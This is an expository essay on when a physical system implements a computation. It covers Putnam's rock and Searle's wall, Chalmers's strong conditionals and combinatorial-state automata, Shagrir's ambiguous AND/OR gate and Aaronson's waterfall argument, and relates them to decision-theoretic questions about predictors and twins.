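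Searle doesn't produce the pattern. Sprevak notes that one could reasonably ask him to, and that Putnam's proof has the advantage of constructing one. The philosopher Jack Copeland later constructed one for the wall, and Scheutz summarises the proof in *Do Walls Compute After All?* Copeland's method is to record the contents of a real computer's registers over a finite run of WordStar, then match each entry to the wall's state at the corresponding time. He was criticising such mappings rather than defending Searle. He thought the proof exposed what was wrong with them, because the computer did all the computing and the wall's states were labelled afterwards.

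Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could block the result. He thought this wouldn't matter much, because he believed that even under a strict definition, nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one.

### Strong conditionals

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock makes the right transitions only by accident. On his view, for a system to implement an automaton's rule "from A, go to B", it must be true that the system would go into state *b* if it were in state *a*, however it got there. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional. It isn't enough that the rock happened to go into *b* each time it was in *a* between 12:00 and 12:07.

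The rock's transitions are unreliable because the rock is an open system. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered total states that belong to none of the seven sets, so it would not have been in *b*. Putnam tries to show that each state causes the next. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the rock's present state and what is happening at its surface, and can calculate its next state from this. But the being also has to know what will happen at the surface during the following minute. Chalmers says that predicting the next state this way is hardly more interesting than fixing the next state and noting that it is then fixed.

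The mapping also omits any states and transitions that didn't occur in the run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and a rule that takes C to D. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so Putnam's procedure assigns no physical state to C, and there is no fact about what the rock would do if it were in C. Chalmers concludes that the rock matches one run of the automaton, not the automaton itself. We would make the same mistake if we concluded that a device computes addition because it once displayed 7,336 when someone typed in 6,288 and 1,048.

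Putnam replied to objections that appeal to what would have happened. On David Lewis's theory, such claims depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't involve similarity. Gravity wouldn't be a law of nature if it worked only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, and his conditionals similarly cover all, or perhaps nearly all, situations in which the system is in the state.

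Decision theorists also need strong conditionals. Suppose your program ends by outputting "defect", and we label the rock's last minute "defect" to match. No state of the rock is labeled "cooperate", so the mapping doesn't determine what the rock would have done if your function had come out the other way. We could draw up another mapping on which the same last minute means "cooperate", but then only our labels would have changed with your choice. Your twin in the other room, unlike the rock, has a state that counts as cooperating and would enter it under some circumstances.

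### A clock and a dial

Chalmers argued in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, that the requirement about what would have happened under other conditions does "all the work" against Putnam. By 1996 he had found that this requirement was not enough, because he could repair Putnam's theorem by adding two ordinary components to the rock.

A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that can be in many states and stays in whichever one it is put. Consider an automaton with four states and these rules: A goes to B, B goes to A, C goes to B, and D goes to C. Suppose the dial is actually at position 1 and the automaton starts in A. We label the successive clock positions A, B, A, B, A. This run doesn't include C or D, so we suppose the dial had been at position 2 instead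 and label the clock positions with the run that starts from C. D is still missing, so we do the same for dial position 3 with the run that starts from D.

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 (actual) | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial 2 | C | B | A | B | A |
| Dial 3 | D | C | B | A | B |

Each state of the automaton now corresponds to a group of cells. For instance, C is "clock at 1 with dial at 2, or clock at 2 with dial at 3". If the system were in either of those cells, the clock would advance one place, the dial would stay where it was, and the system would be in a cell marked B, as the rules require. Every other cell would also lead to the state the rules require, except those in the last column, where the clock has no next place. Chalmers handles these by letting the clock run forever, which he thinks is realistic enough for physical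 systems that change continuously.

So any object that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even when implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold. Most objects probably contain both. Chalmers suggests radioactive decay as a clock and the marks on a rock as a dial, and Sprevak observes that one could put a wristwatch inside.

This did not trouble Chalmers much, because he thinks automata without inputs were never worth implementing. From each starting state, such a machine can only follow a fixed path until it enters a loop, though some paths may join. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but only the person would have acted differently if her surroundings had been different. An agent in a decision problem also needs at least one input, because its decision function takes a situation and returns an act.

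### Machines with inputs

When an automaton has inputs and outputs, each rule specifies the new state and output that follow from a given state and input. The two-state machine that adds column by column is an automaton of this kind. Putnam did not claim that a rock implements every such machine, because a rock usually lacks the right inputs and outputs, and he accepted that we can't label those however we like.

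Sprevak explains why that restriction is necessary. If any physical event could count as a keystroke, we could treat the changing condition of a thin shell around the rock as the inputs and outputs, and apply Putnam's method to the shell as well. So we have to require inputs and outputs of a particular physical kind, such as pressed keys and printed characters.

Putnam made the more limited claim that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. He thought this was enough to damage functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on having the right internal organisation, because any system with the right outward behaviour would also count as having the right organisation.

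Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping again covers only one run. A clock inside a rock advances the same way whatever you type, so it can't mirror an automaton that would enter one state if you typed 7 and another if you typed 9. Two authors resist this objection by questioning whether it matters what the automaton would have done with other inputs.

Scheutz treats the surface of a wall as its input region. He labels the surface's successive conditions with the letters of the string the automaton is supposed to read, and he labels the interior with the resulting states. The labels exist only for that string, so he says it makes no sense to ask what the wall would have done with another, and that the requirement is trivially satisfied. He also doubts that we can require correct behaviour in other circumstances at all, because a real computer malfunctions near a strong magnet. The magnet is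 a fair reason to limit strong conditionals to normal conditions, which Chalmers allows. But typing a different number falls within normal conditions, and an account that doesn't cover a second input leaves out what distinguishes a function from a single answer.

Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* has a better argument, though it concerns experience. It starts from a toy machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that moves through three positions, one per second, unless someone applies a brake. A diagram of the machine has branches because the brake may or may not be applied. If we know the brake will stay off, the branches disappear, and any counter can match the wheel for a limited time. Bishop then considers a robot that is supposed to see red because of the program it runs. If we know all the inputs it will receive over some period, we can delete the branches it won't use, one at a time. The robot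 still goes through the same states, but by the end it does no more than a counter with labelled states. Bishop argues that its experience could not have faded, since the only things that changed were instructions it never executed. So if running the program was enough for experience, a counter has experience too, and experience is everywhere. He takes this to refute the idea that running a program is enough.

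Chalmers told Bishop that the two robots differ because the stripped one no longer responds to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answered with a robot whose camera has jammed, so it receives an image of red no matter what is in front of it. That robot doesn't respond to colours either, but its program is intact, and Bishop sees no reason why its experience should change.

Even if Bishop is right about experience, his argument leaves the strong conditional in place as a requirement for computing a function. He allows that recognising a string of symbols may depend on how a system would have treated other strings, and denies only that having an experience does. If someone removed your twin's unused branches, it would still press the same button as you today. But if the payoffs had been different, you might have pressed another button, and the stripped twin would not have. It would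 match you today because someone had made it from a copy of you, as a recording matches a performance.

### The machine that tests for primes and prints zero

Chalmers found that something close to Putnam's limited claim is true even with strong conditionals. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number you give it. Another might work through a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, but print 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result. Nobody could tell the two machines apart from the outside.

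The simple device needs a dial, as before, and a record of its inputs before it implements the prime tester. The record could be a strip of paper that gets a new mark with each input. The record ensures that every possible sequence of inputs leaves the device in a different physical state. Without it, two different histories could leave the device in the same state even though they would leave the prime tester in different states, and no mapping could be correct for both.

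Suppose the prime tester does one division per step, by 2, then by 3, and so on up to the square root of the number, and the user types nothing while it works. We map each possible record to the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs.

| What the record shows | State of the prime tester | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about to divide 7 by 2 | 0 |
| 7, blank | has found that 7 is prime | 0 |
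| 9 | about to divide 9 by 2 | 0 |
| 9, blank | about to divide 9 by 3 | 0 |
| 9, blank, blank | has found that 9 is not prime | 0 |

The strong conditionals hold. If the record were "9, blank" and another blank came in, it would become "9, blank, blank", which we have mapped to the correct next state. If the user had typed 7 instead, the record would have been different, but we have mapped that record to a state too. Extra dial positions correspond to any states that the prime tester can't reach from its usual starting point. The outputs are right because they are always 0. The device is therefore testing for primes by the definition for automata with inputs, even though it has never divided anything.

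Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but says we seem to be stuck with it. He considers requiring that the states be causally relevant, since the record has no effect on what the device prints. But the real prime tester's calculations have no effect on what it prints either, so a rule that excluded the fake might also exclude the real machine. He adds that if minds depended on automata of this sort, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would be mentally alike, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera. Sprevak notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith later reached a similar result from even weaker assumptions.

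Another argument for the same conclusion starts from a textbook theorem that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement some simpler automaton with that behaviour. For the two machines above, this simpler automaton has a single state and prints 0. If a system's mental life comes only from the simplest automaton that explains its behaviour, then two systems that behave alike have the same mental life. Chalmers says one must either drop that principle or look for a different kind of automaton to avoid this conclusion.

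Matching input-output behaviour therefore doesn't determine which algorithm a system is running. The two machines compute the same function, which gives 0 for every number, using procedures that have nothing in common. This is a difficulty for *Cheating Death in Damascus*, because its advice concerns algorithms and not just functions. Suppose one agent always defects after long thought and another always defects without thinking. If the second agent keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial, it runs the first agent's algorithm under the definition so far. We need a stricter definition if "the same algorithm" is to mean more than "the same behaviour".

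### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers responds by replacing the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial-state automaton. The states of an ordinary finite-state automaton have no inner structure, so we can map each one to an arbitrary collection of physical states. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of several parts, like the squares on a tape or the cells in a grid, each of which can take a few values. The rules determine each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the input. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values.

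A small counter shows why this is much harder to fake. It has two binary digits and runs through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The right digit flips at every step, and the left digit flips whenever the right one is 1. If we treat the four numbers as unstructured states, any clock implements the counter.

Now suppose we treat the digits as separate parts and try to find them in a rock that has a clock in each half. We label the first four positions of the left clock 0, 0, 1, 1, and those of the right clock 0, 1, 0, 1. While both clocks are at the same position, the rock counts correctly. But the conditionals also cover the case in which the left clock is at its first position and the right clock is at its second. The labels there are 0 and 1, so the next state should be 10, but the clocks move on to their second and third positions, which are labeled 0 and 0. We can't fix this by choosing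 other labels, because the left clock moves on in the same way whatever the right clock is doing, while in a working counter the left digit's next value depends on the right digit.

The same requirement rules out the fake prime tester. A real one might store the number it is testing in one place and the current divisor in another. If someone changed the divisor from 3 to 5, the machine would continue from 5. The strip of paper has no separate place for the divisor.

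Combinatorial-state automata can't compute anything that ordinary finite-state automata can't. They only place stricter requirements on the physical system that implements them. Chalmers did find one trick that meets those requirements. At each step, every part records the whole previous contents of every part, so every combination leaves a distinct trace, and we can label the traces as we please. Giving each part its own record of the inputs wouldn't be enough, because each part has to respond to all the others, which is also why the two clocks failed. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times their original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. With as many parts as a brain has, that would take a fraction of a second.

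Chalmers therefore thinks the problem is solved for any object we could ever meet. It still bothers him that an impossibly large system would satisfy his definition without seeming to do the computation. He thinks we should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details to others.

### Whether separate parts are enough

Sprevak argues that the answer now depends on what counts as a separate part. Any combinatorial-state automaton can be rewritten as an ordinary one. If the parts have the values 1, 2 and 1, for example, we can use them as exponents of the first three primes and write the whole state as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Every list gives a different number, and we can recover the list by factorising, so the two descriptions seem to differ only in notation. If a rock with a clock and a dial implements the machine whose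 states are numbers, only the demand for physically independent parts stops it from implementing the machine whose states are lists. Chalmers makes the same point. The question is whether "a distinct region for each part" is the right way to express that demand.

The condition is in some ways too strict. A computer could hold several values in the same place as signals of different frequencies, as AM radio stations do when they broadcast through the same air. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told them apart by their timing. Chalmers had noticed a similar case, in which an ordinary computer moves data around its memory and uses pointers to keep track of it. He suggests that we might either loosen the condition or say that the computer implements a more complicated machine, which includes the pointers and is related to the simpler one purely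 mathematically.

Sprevak also argues that the condition is too lax, which would be more serious, since the rock would then satisfy it. He picks out as many neighbouring regions of the rock as the machine has parts. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any automaton we like. He counts the conditions along the shared borders as messages between the regions, which together then go through the states of the combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak adds that it is "not hard" to extend this to what would have happened in other circumstances, but he doesn't show how, and that is the difficult step. To implement the two-digit counter, the left half of the rock would have to behave differently for each state the right half might have been in, and go on doing so at every later step. Chalmers's argument about growth suggests that a rock with no suitable wiring could do this only by storing more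 and more information. Until someone gives the construction, it seems fair to regard the rock as excluded.

Other critics object that Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata describe algorithms poorly. Chalmers proposed to cover every other kind of computer by translating it into one of these automata. Sprevak replies that a translation can preserve what a machine computes but lose how it computes it. A Turing machine, for instance, has a small control unit that moves along a tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it has to pass every square in between. In the translation, the control unit and the tape squares become entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. We could label some entries "control" and others "data", but other kinds of computer are divided differently, so each kind would need its own labels. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and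 Models of Computation*, objects that these automata are too powerful because they can do any computation in a single step.

These objections don't support the claim that the rock runs every program, because the rock still lacks the connections that even the crude description requires. But they matter for twins that are not exact copies. Adding by counting and adding in columns use different steps, and we can't use a formalism in which a machine could do the whole sum at once to decide which differences are big enough to make a different algorithm.

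In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), Scheutz argues that accounts which match physical states to abstract states can't escape Putnam's theorem. He replaces them with an account of how physical systems realise functions that starts from physical theories. Under a definition he proposed later, in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001), two systems that can match each other's transitions may count as implementing the same thing even if their structures differ, so the definition gives up part of what Chalmers was trying to capture.

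### Accepting the theorem

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, instead keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program a human brain does. The bucket then has a mind only if implementing the right program is enough for having one, and he thinks nobody should have believed that. Cognitive scientists start from abilities such as learning a language or planning a journey and use programs to explain them. A bucket has no such abilities for a program to explain. He adds that electrical engineers have never worried about Searle's wall.

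This reply is sensible for cognitive science but less useful to a decision theorist. She could similarly accept that the rock computes her decision function, but say that its behaviour depends on her choice only if some further condition is met. She would then have to specify that condition, since computing the same function would no longer distinguish predictors from rocks.

Chalmers's stricter account avoids that difficulty, at least for physically possible objects, and he takes it to answer Searle as well. On his account, whether a wall implements a given program is an objective matter, and it almost certainly doesn't implement WordStar. He partly accepts Searle's view that computation is in the eye of the observer. Every system implements a trivial machine with one state, most implement one with two, and a computer or a brain implements many machines at once, depending on which parts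 we look at and in how much detail. These descriptions can all be true at once, and an observer can choose among them. Chalmers considers this harmless because very few systems implement any given complex machine.

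## A circuit that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

Chalmers allows many descriptions of a single object. These usually cover different parts of it or use different levels of detail, so they can all be true. But some devices have two descriptions that cover the same wires at the same moment, at the same level of detail, and still differ on which function the device computes.

This can happen even with the simplest computing components. A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

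| Inputs | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Three voltages and two groupings

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a gate that works with three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to sort the three ranges into two groups, counting the middle range either as 0, along with low, or as 1, along with high. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

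| Input voltages | Output voltage | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate if middle counts as 0 and an OR gate if middle counts as 1. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's strong conditionals, because the table covers every pair of inputs the wires could carry, not only the pairs they did carry. Each input also has its own wire, so the device has the separate parts that Chalmers requires.

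Putnam's proof that a rock implements every program groups unrelated physical states to match one run. Here each group is an unbroken range of voltages, which anyone could check with a voltmeter. Most readings also fail. Suppose we put low and high in one group and middle in the other. Two low inputs give a low output, while a low input and a high input give a middle output. Under this grouping, the two pairs of inputs are the same but their outputs differ, so no logic function fits. Of the sixteen logic functions of two inputs, this device computes only AND and OR, as long as we use the same code on all three wires.

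Larger circuits can have the same ambiguity. Suppose we connect four of these gates in a row, with each one's output feeding the next. The row is either four ANDs or four ORs. We can't read it as a mixture, because a voltage that counts as 1 when it leaves one gate must count as 1 when it enters the next. But Shagrir has another gate whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate under both groupings. If we alternate the two kinds, starting with the new one, the row computes AND, AND, AND, AND under one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. The row then outputs 1 under the first grouping only if all five of its inputs are 1, while under the second a 1 on the last input is enough.

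Shagrir has no general proof, but he thinks someone could build a circuit of any size this way, including its memory, so that it runs two equally complex machines. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, one brain built from such gates might have two minds. Chalmers accepts that possibility and doesn't find it very troubling.

### Swapping the labels

An ordinary gate with only two voltage ranges is also ambiguous. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe one in *The indeterminacy of computation* (2021). Its output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. They trace essentially the same example to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz, around 1950.

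Logicians call AND and OR duals because swapping every 0 and 1 in the truth table for one gives the table for the other. Some functions are their own duals, so the choice of labels doesn't affect them. NOT is one, since it reverses its input whichever voltage we call 1. Of the 2^(2ⁿ) logic functions with *n* inputs, 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) are self-dual, which is one in four for two inputs, one in sixteen for three, and one in 65,536 for five. So the ambiguity affects a larger share of functions as the number of inputs grows.

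Swapping the labels on a binary adding circuit usually adds just one to its result (ignoring any overflow), so 2 and 3 give 6 instead of 5. Each column of the sum has three inputs (two digits and a carry) and two outputs (a digit and a new carry), and both outputs are self-dual. But the circuit usually has a wire that stays low to indicate that there is no carry into the first column, and under the swapped labels that wire indicates a carry.

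The ambiguity also arises outside binary systems. Suppose a box puts out a voltage equal to the sum of its two input voltages. Given 2 volts and 3 volts, it puts out 5. If a voltage of *x* stands for the number *x*, the box adds. If a voltage of *x* stands for 2ˣ, the box has multiplied 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rules multiply this way, by adding lengths marked with a logarithmic scale. Fresco and colleagues argue that anyone who insists the box really only adds, because 2 volts and 3 volts make 5, is confusing voltages accumulating in a wire with the addition of numbers.

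Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that grouping and labelling are separate sources of ambiguity. Swapping labels changes only what the physical states mean, while regrouping changes the pattern of states. Shagrir's gate doesn't make this difference obvious, because AND and OR are duals and either regrouping or swapping labels can turn one into the other. So they describe a gate whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. This gate computes OR if middle counts as 1, but if middle counts as 0 it computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and can't be obtained from OR by swapping labels.

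*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the AND/OR gate to argue that computation depends on an observer and therefore can't be what makes a system conscious. But someone who thinks a mind depends on the pattern of causes in a brain can answer that swapping labels doesn't alter the pattern. Shagrir's regrouping is harder to answer this way because it involves two patterns in the same gate.

### What the voltages represent

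Shagrir thinks his gate implements both AND and OR but typically computes only one, depending on what its states represent. Suppose its inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of a surface. The gate computes AND if its output represents pressure on both sides, and OR if its output represents pressure on at least one side.

Shagrir defends this semantic view in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020). The main argument for it is that the gate's physical organisation is the same on both readings, so something else must determine which function it computes, and what its states represent would do so. Michael Rescorla also gives representation a role, although Papayannopoulos and colleagues list him among those who appeal to the scientist's aims.

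Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, objects that the difference between the two pressure sensors is causal, not representational. The sensors differ in how the device responds to the voltages it receives. Fresco and colleagues add that the semantic view needs a theory of representation, and philosophers don't agree on one. The view is also unattractive to anyone who hoped to explain how brains represent things by saying what they compute, because it explains computation in terms of representation.

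### What the gate is connected to

In *Computation without Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini denies that representation helps determine what a system computes. He says that what it computes depends on the functional properties that appear in a mechanistic explanation, which describes how a system's parts and their activities produce what it does. For example, if Shagrir's gate is part of a robot, and any output above 2.5 volts moves an arm, the gate works as an OR gate there. We can find this out by tracing the wires, without asking what anything represents.

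Fresco and colleagues give a good example from biology, a locust neuron that responds to approaching objects. Its signals depend on how large an object looks and how fast it is approaching, and the two signals add up where the neuron's branches meet. Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found evidence that the branches compress their signals, roughly as logarithms do, and that the next part of the cell reverses the compression. So although the voltages add, the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues say that the neighbouring parts "tap off" multiplication from a zone that could equally well be adding. They don't think this removes the ambiguity, since other neighbours could tap off addition, perhaps at the same time.

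Shagrir objects that the ambiguity can spread to whatever the gate is connected to. Suppose the arm doesn't move at low voltage, moves slightly at middle voltage and moves a lot at high voltage. We now have to decide whether a slight movement counts as moving, which is the same question as before. We could describe the movements in purely physical terms instead, but then a robot with metal arms could never compute the same function as a person. Fresco and colleagues concede that we may sometimes have to settle for a relative answer, such as that the gate computes AND if its neighbours compute some other given function. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that some mechanists have turned to facts about the wider environment.

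Other mechanists refuse to choose between AND and OR. Dimitri Coelho Mollo holds that the gate computes the basic three-valued function, whose values are low, middle and high. Shagrir grants that the gate implements this function and that AND and OR both follow from it. But he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that only the three-valued function matters for having a mind, because someone could then turn out not to have a mind if her neurons had three stable states instead of two. Joe Dewhurst goes further and holds that the function a gate computes depends on its particular voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates would then compute different functions if one ran on 0 to 10 volts and the other on 50 to 100 volts.

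The choice affects what an FDT agent can infer about a twin. Suppose you and your twin each decide with one of Shagrir's gates. Your lever moves to "cooperate" when your gate's output exceeds 2.5 volts, but hers moves there only when her gate's output exceeds 5. If each gate receives one high input and one low, both outputs are middle, so you cooperate and she defects. If we let the levers determine the function, you are computing OR and she is computing AND. If we use the three-valued function, you are both computing the same thing, and you can infer both choices from its output if you know how the levers work. An FDT agent who knew this would therefore do better with the three-valued description. But that description wouldn't apply to another twin with ordinary two-voltage gates, even if that twin always chose as you did.

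### Who encodes and decodes

On another approach, whether a device computes depends on how someone uses it. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) defines computing as the use of a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. To add 01 and 10, a user encodes the two numbers as voltages, lets the circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. If the circuit works, she would have got the same answer on paper. Before she can rely on the circuit instead of paper, she needs a well-tested theory of how it behaves and a way of representing numbers in it.

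On this account, a designer chooses that high voltage means 1, and a different choice can produce a different computation even if the circuit stays the same. Someone who uses high for 1 throughout is using the two-voltage gate to compute AND, and someone who uses the opposite code is using it to compute OR. The codes for inputs and outputs can also differ. For example, computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance encode inputs as the timing and phase of radio pulses and read outputs from the intensity of a signal.

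Horsman and colleagues argue that this doesn't make computation a matter of opinion, because it is a fact whether a student is encoding problems into a calculator and decoding the results, and an observer could be wrong about it. A cat that walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving a differential equation would not be computing the solution, because cats can't encode or decode differential equations. A device that nobody is using is only potentially a computer, just as hieroglyphs communicated nothing while nobody could read them.

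This account handles Newcomb's problem fairly well, since a predictor who fills a box according to a model's output is certainly decoding it. It is less clear how the account applies to a brain, which has no separate user. Horsman and colleagues don't require the user to be human or conscious. In a later paper, *When does a control system compute?* (2026), they argue that the system under control can act as the user, so even a purely mechanical governor that regulates a steam engine is computing. That brings their account close to Piccinini's, and Shagrir's objection about the arm would seem to apply to the steam engine too. Two users with opposite codes could also share one gate, which would then compute AND for one and OR for the other.

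*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that computation can't rest on encoding and decoding alone. Once we specify the voltage ranges, the circuit determines whether a voltage opens the next transistor, however anyone interprets it. This is a good reason to think that a causal pattern can exist without a user. But Shagrir's gate has such a pattern and still fits both AND and OR.

### What we are trying to explain

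Curtis-Trudel thinks we should expect more than one answer. In *Computation in Context*, he borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for "the number", she can't answer until she knows whether you mean cards or packs. The answers 52 and 1 are both correct, and this doesn't make counting meaningless. Curtis-Trudel argues that a system similarly implements a computation only relative to a mapping, which he calls a labelling scheme. Once we choose a scheme, experiments can show whether the system implements a given machine under it.

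Engineers group voltages around two levels, near 0 volts and near 2 or 3 volts, because modern chips are stable at those levels. Calling the higher group 1 is mostly a matter of convention, and some early electronic computers called the lower group 1 instead.

Natural systems are harder because they don't come with a convention for decoding their states. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) distinguishes computers that people build with a particular decoding in mind from systems such as brains and insect colonies, for which a scientist has to infer or impose one. Wolpert and Korbel prove that any system capable of running every program can count as performing infinitely many computations, depending on the decoding. Their proof assigns each program the set of physical states in which that program is loaded, so it doesn't follow that a laptop running one program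 is running all the others. But they also say that many natural systems can count as performing infinitely many computations even though they can't run every program.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that scientists can choose between computational descriptions with the same methods they use to choose between physical hypotheses that fit the same data. This may be enough for cognitive science, but two scientists with different questions could reasonably choose different descriptions of the same brain. An agent wondering what her predictor computes would still need to know which description bears on its forecast.

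### Whether anything has to choose

Schweizer thinks only our interests settle the matter. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), he compares computational descriptions to descriptions of a mechanical clock. We can call the clock a timekeeper, a crude thermometer (since its parts warm up with the room) or a doorstop, and none of these is its real nature. We call a desktop computer a computer because that helps us predict what it will do.

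Schweizer also argues against making causes part of the definition. Suppose you work through a simple Turing machine's program by hand, drawing the tape again after each step. Anyone can see from the page that you have carried out the computation correctly. But no drawing causes the next one, and nobody knows how your brain produced them. He concludes that computation requires only that the right sequence occur, whatever causes it.

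The example is less convincing if we consider you and the page together. If one drawing had been different, you would have followed the rules from there and drawn something else next, so the strong conditionals hold, though they depend on a person. A printed copy of the drawings would not respond to a change this way.

Schweizer's appeal to usefulness raises a similar problem. Treating Shagrir's gate as an AND gate or an OR gate is useful because either description correctly predicts its output for pairs of inputs that nobody has tried. Treating it as an XOR gate under either grouping would give wrong predictions, whatever our interests. Our interests may decide between AND and OR, but the circuit's behavior rules out the other fourteen functions.

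## A waterfall read as a chess player: when the translation does the work

Shagrir's gate becomes an AND gate or an OR gate under codes that fit on one line. The code that turns a wall into a word processor is far longer, because it needs a separate entry for every step of the run. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the amount of computation needed to use such a code can show whether the object does any of the computing.

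### Asking a waterfall for a move

Aaronson starts with the argument he wants to refute. Each starting state of the water at Niagara Falls leads to one final state, and if the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states lead to different final states. Suppose we pick any *n* starting states, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, which lead to final states *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and any way of shuffling the numbers from 1 to *n*. If the shuffle sends 1 to 17, we label *s*₁ "1" and *t*₁ "17", and we label the other states in the same way. Under these labels, the falling water carries out the shuffle, which could be one that represents a program for playing chess.

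Chalmers's complaint that Putnam's mapping covered only one run doesn't apply here, because the labels cover all *n* starting states. If the water had started in *s*₂ instead, it would have ended in the state with the right label for *s*₂. (Chalmers could still object that the waterfall has no separate parts for separate pieces of information.)

Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a move. A player has to convert her chess position into a starting state of the water, then convert the water's final state into a move. But the water doesn't follow the rules of chess, so she can't tell from its final state which move is good. She has to go back to her original position and find a good move there, or consult a list that somebody compiled by finding good moves. Either way, the work of choosing the move happens in the translation, and she could have done it without the waterfall.

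We can test whether a system helps with a task by comparing the most efficient way of doing the task with access to the system to the most efficient way without it. If both need about the same resources, the system contributed nothing. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar amounts of time and memory. He has no proof, and he says one can't be certain without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

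He allows only "reasonable" descriptions of the water, which might seem to assume his conclusion, but he argues that every computational problem presupposes some way of writing down its inputs and outputs. Factoring would be trivial if whole numbers always came as lists of their prime factors, but nobody thinks this makes factoring easy. Similarly, if our way of describing the water already includes the answers to chess problems, then the problem we are solving involves chess as well as the waterfall.

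### How weak the translator has to be

Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory a problem takes as its inputs get larger. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a computer can answer it in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. A reduction is a way of solving one problem using a device that answers another. Anyone who says the waterfall plays chess is in effect proposing a reduction from chess to waterfalls.

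Aaronson points out that complexity theorists also have trouble with reductions that solve the problem themselves, which came up when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. Suppose a problem counts as one of the hardest if a computer that could look up answers to it could solve every other problem in P in polynomial time. Then every problem in P counts, since the computer can ignore those answers and solve the other problem itself. A popular fix is to limit the computer's working memory to about log *n* bits for an input of *n* bits, or roughly 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Theorists expect that such a computer can't solve every problem in P without those answers. Aaronson concludes that an equivalence between chess and a waterfall means something only if a translator that can't play chess can translate between them.

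Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, express the idea as a rough inequality. If a machine simulates a target computation through a decoder, then

max{complexity of machine, complexity of decoder} ≥ complexity of target.

If the decoder is as complex as the target, the inequality holds however simple the machine is, so we learn nothing about the machine. The machine must supply the remaining complexity only when the decoder is simpler than the target.

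Cotler and Rezchikov give the example of a machine that stores a starting state *s* and then writes a 1 at every step. The decoder counts the 1s and runs a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) from *s* for that many steps. With this decoder, a machine that only keeps a tally simulates a universal computer. Cotler and Rezchikov exclude this case by requiring the decoder's running time to stay within a limit set by the length of its output. If the universal machine gets stuck in one state, the decoder's output stays the same length while the number of steps it must run grows with the tally, so no such limit can hold.

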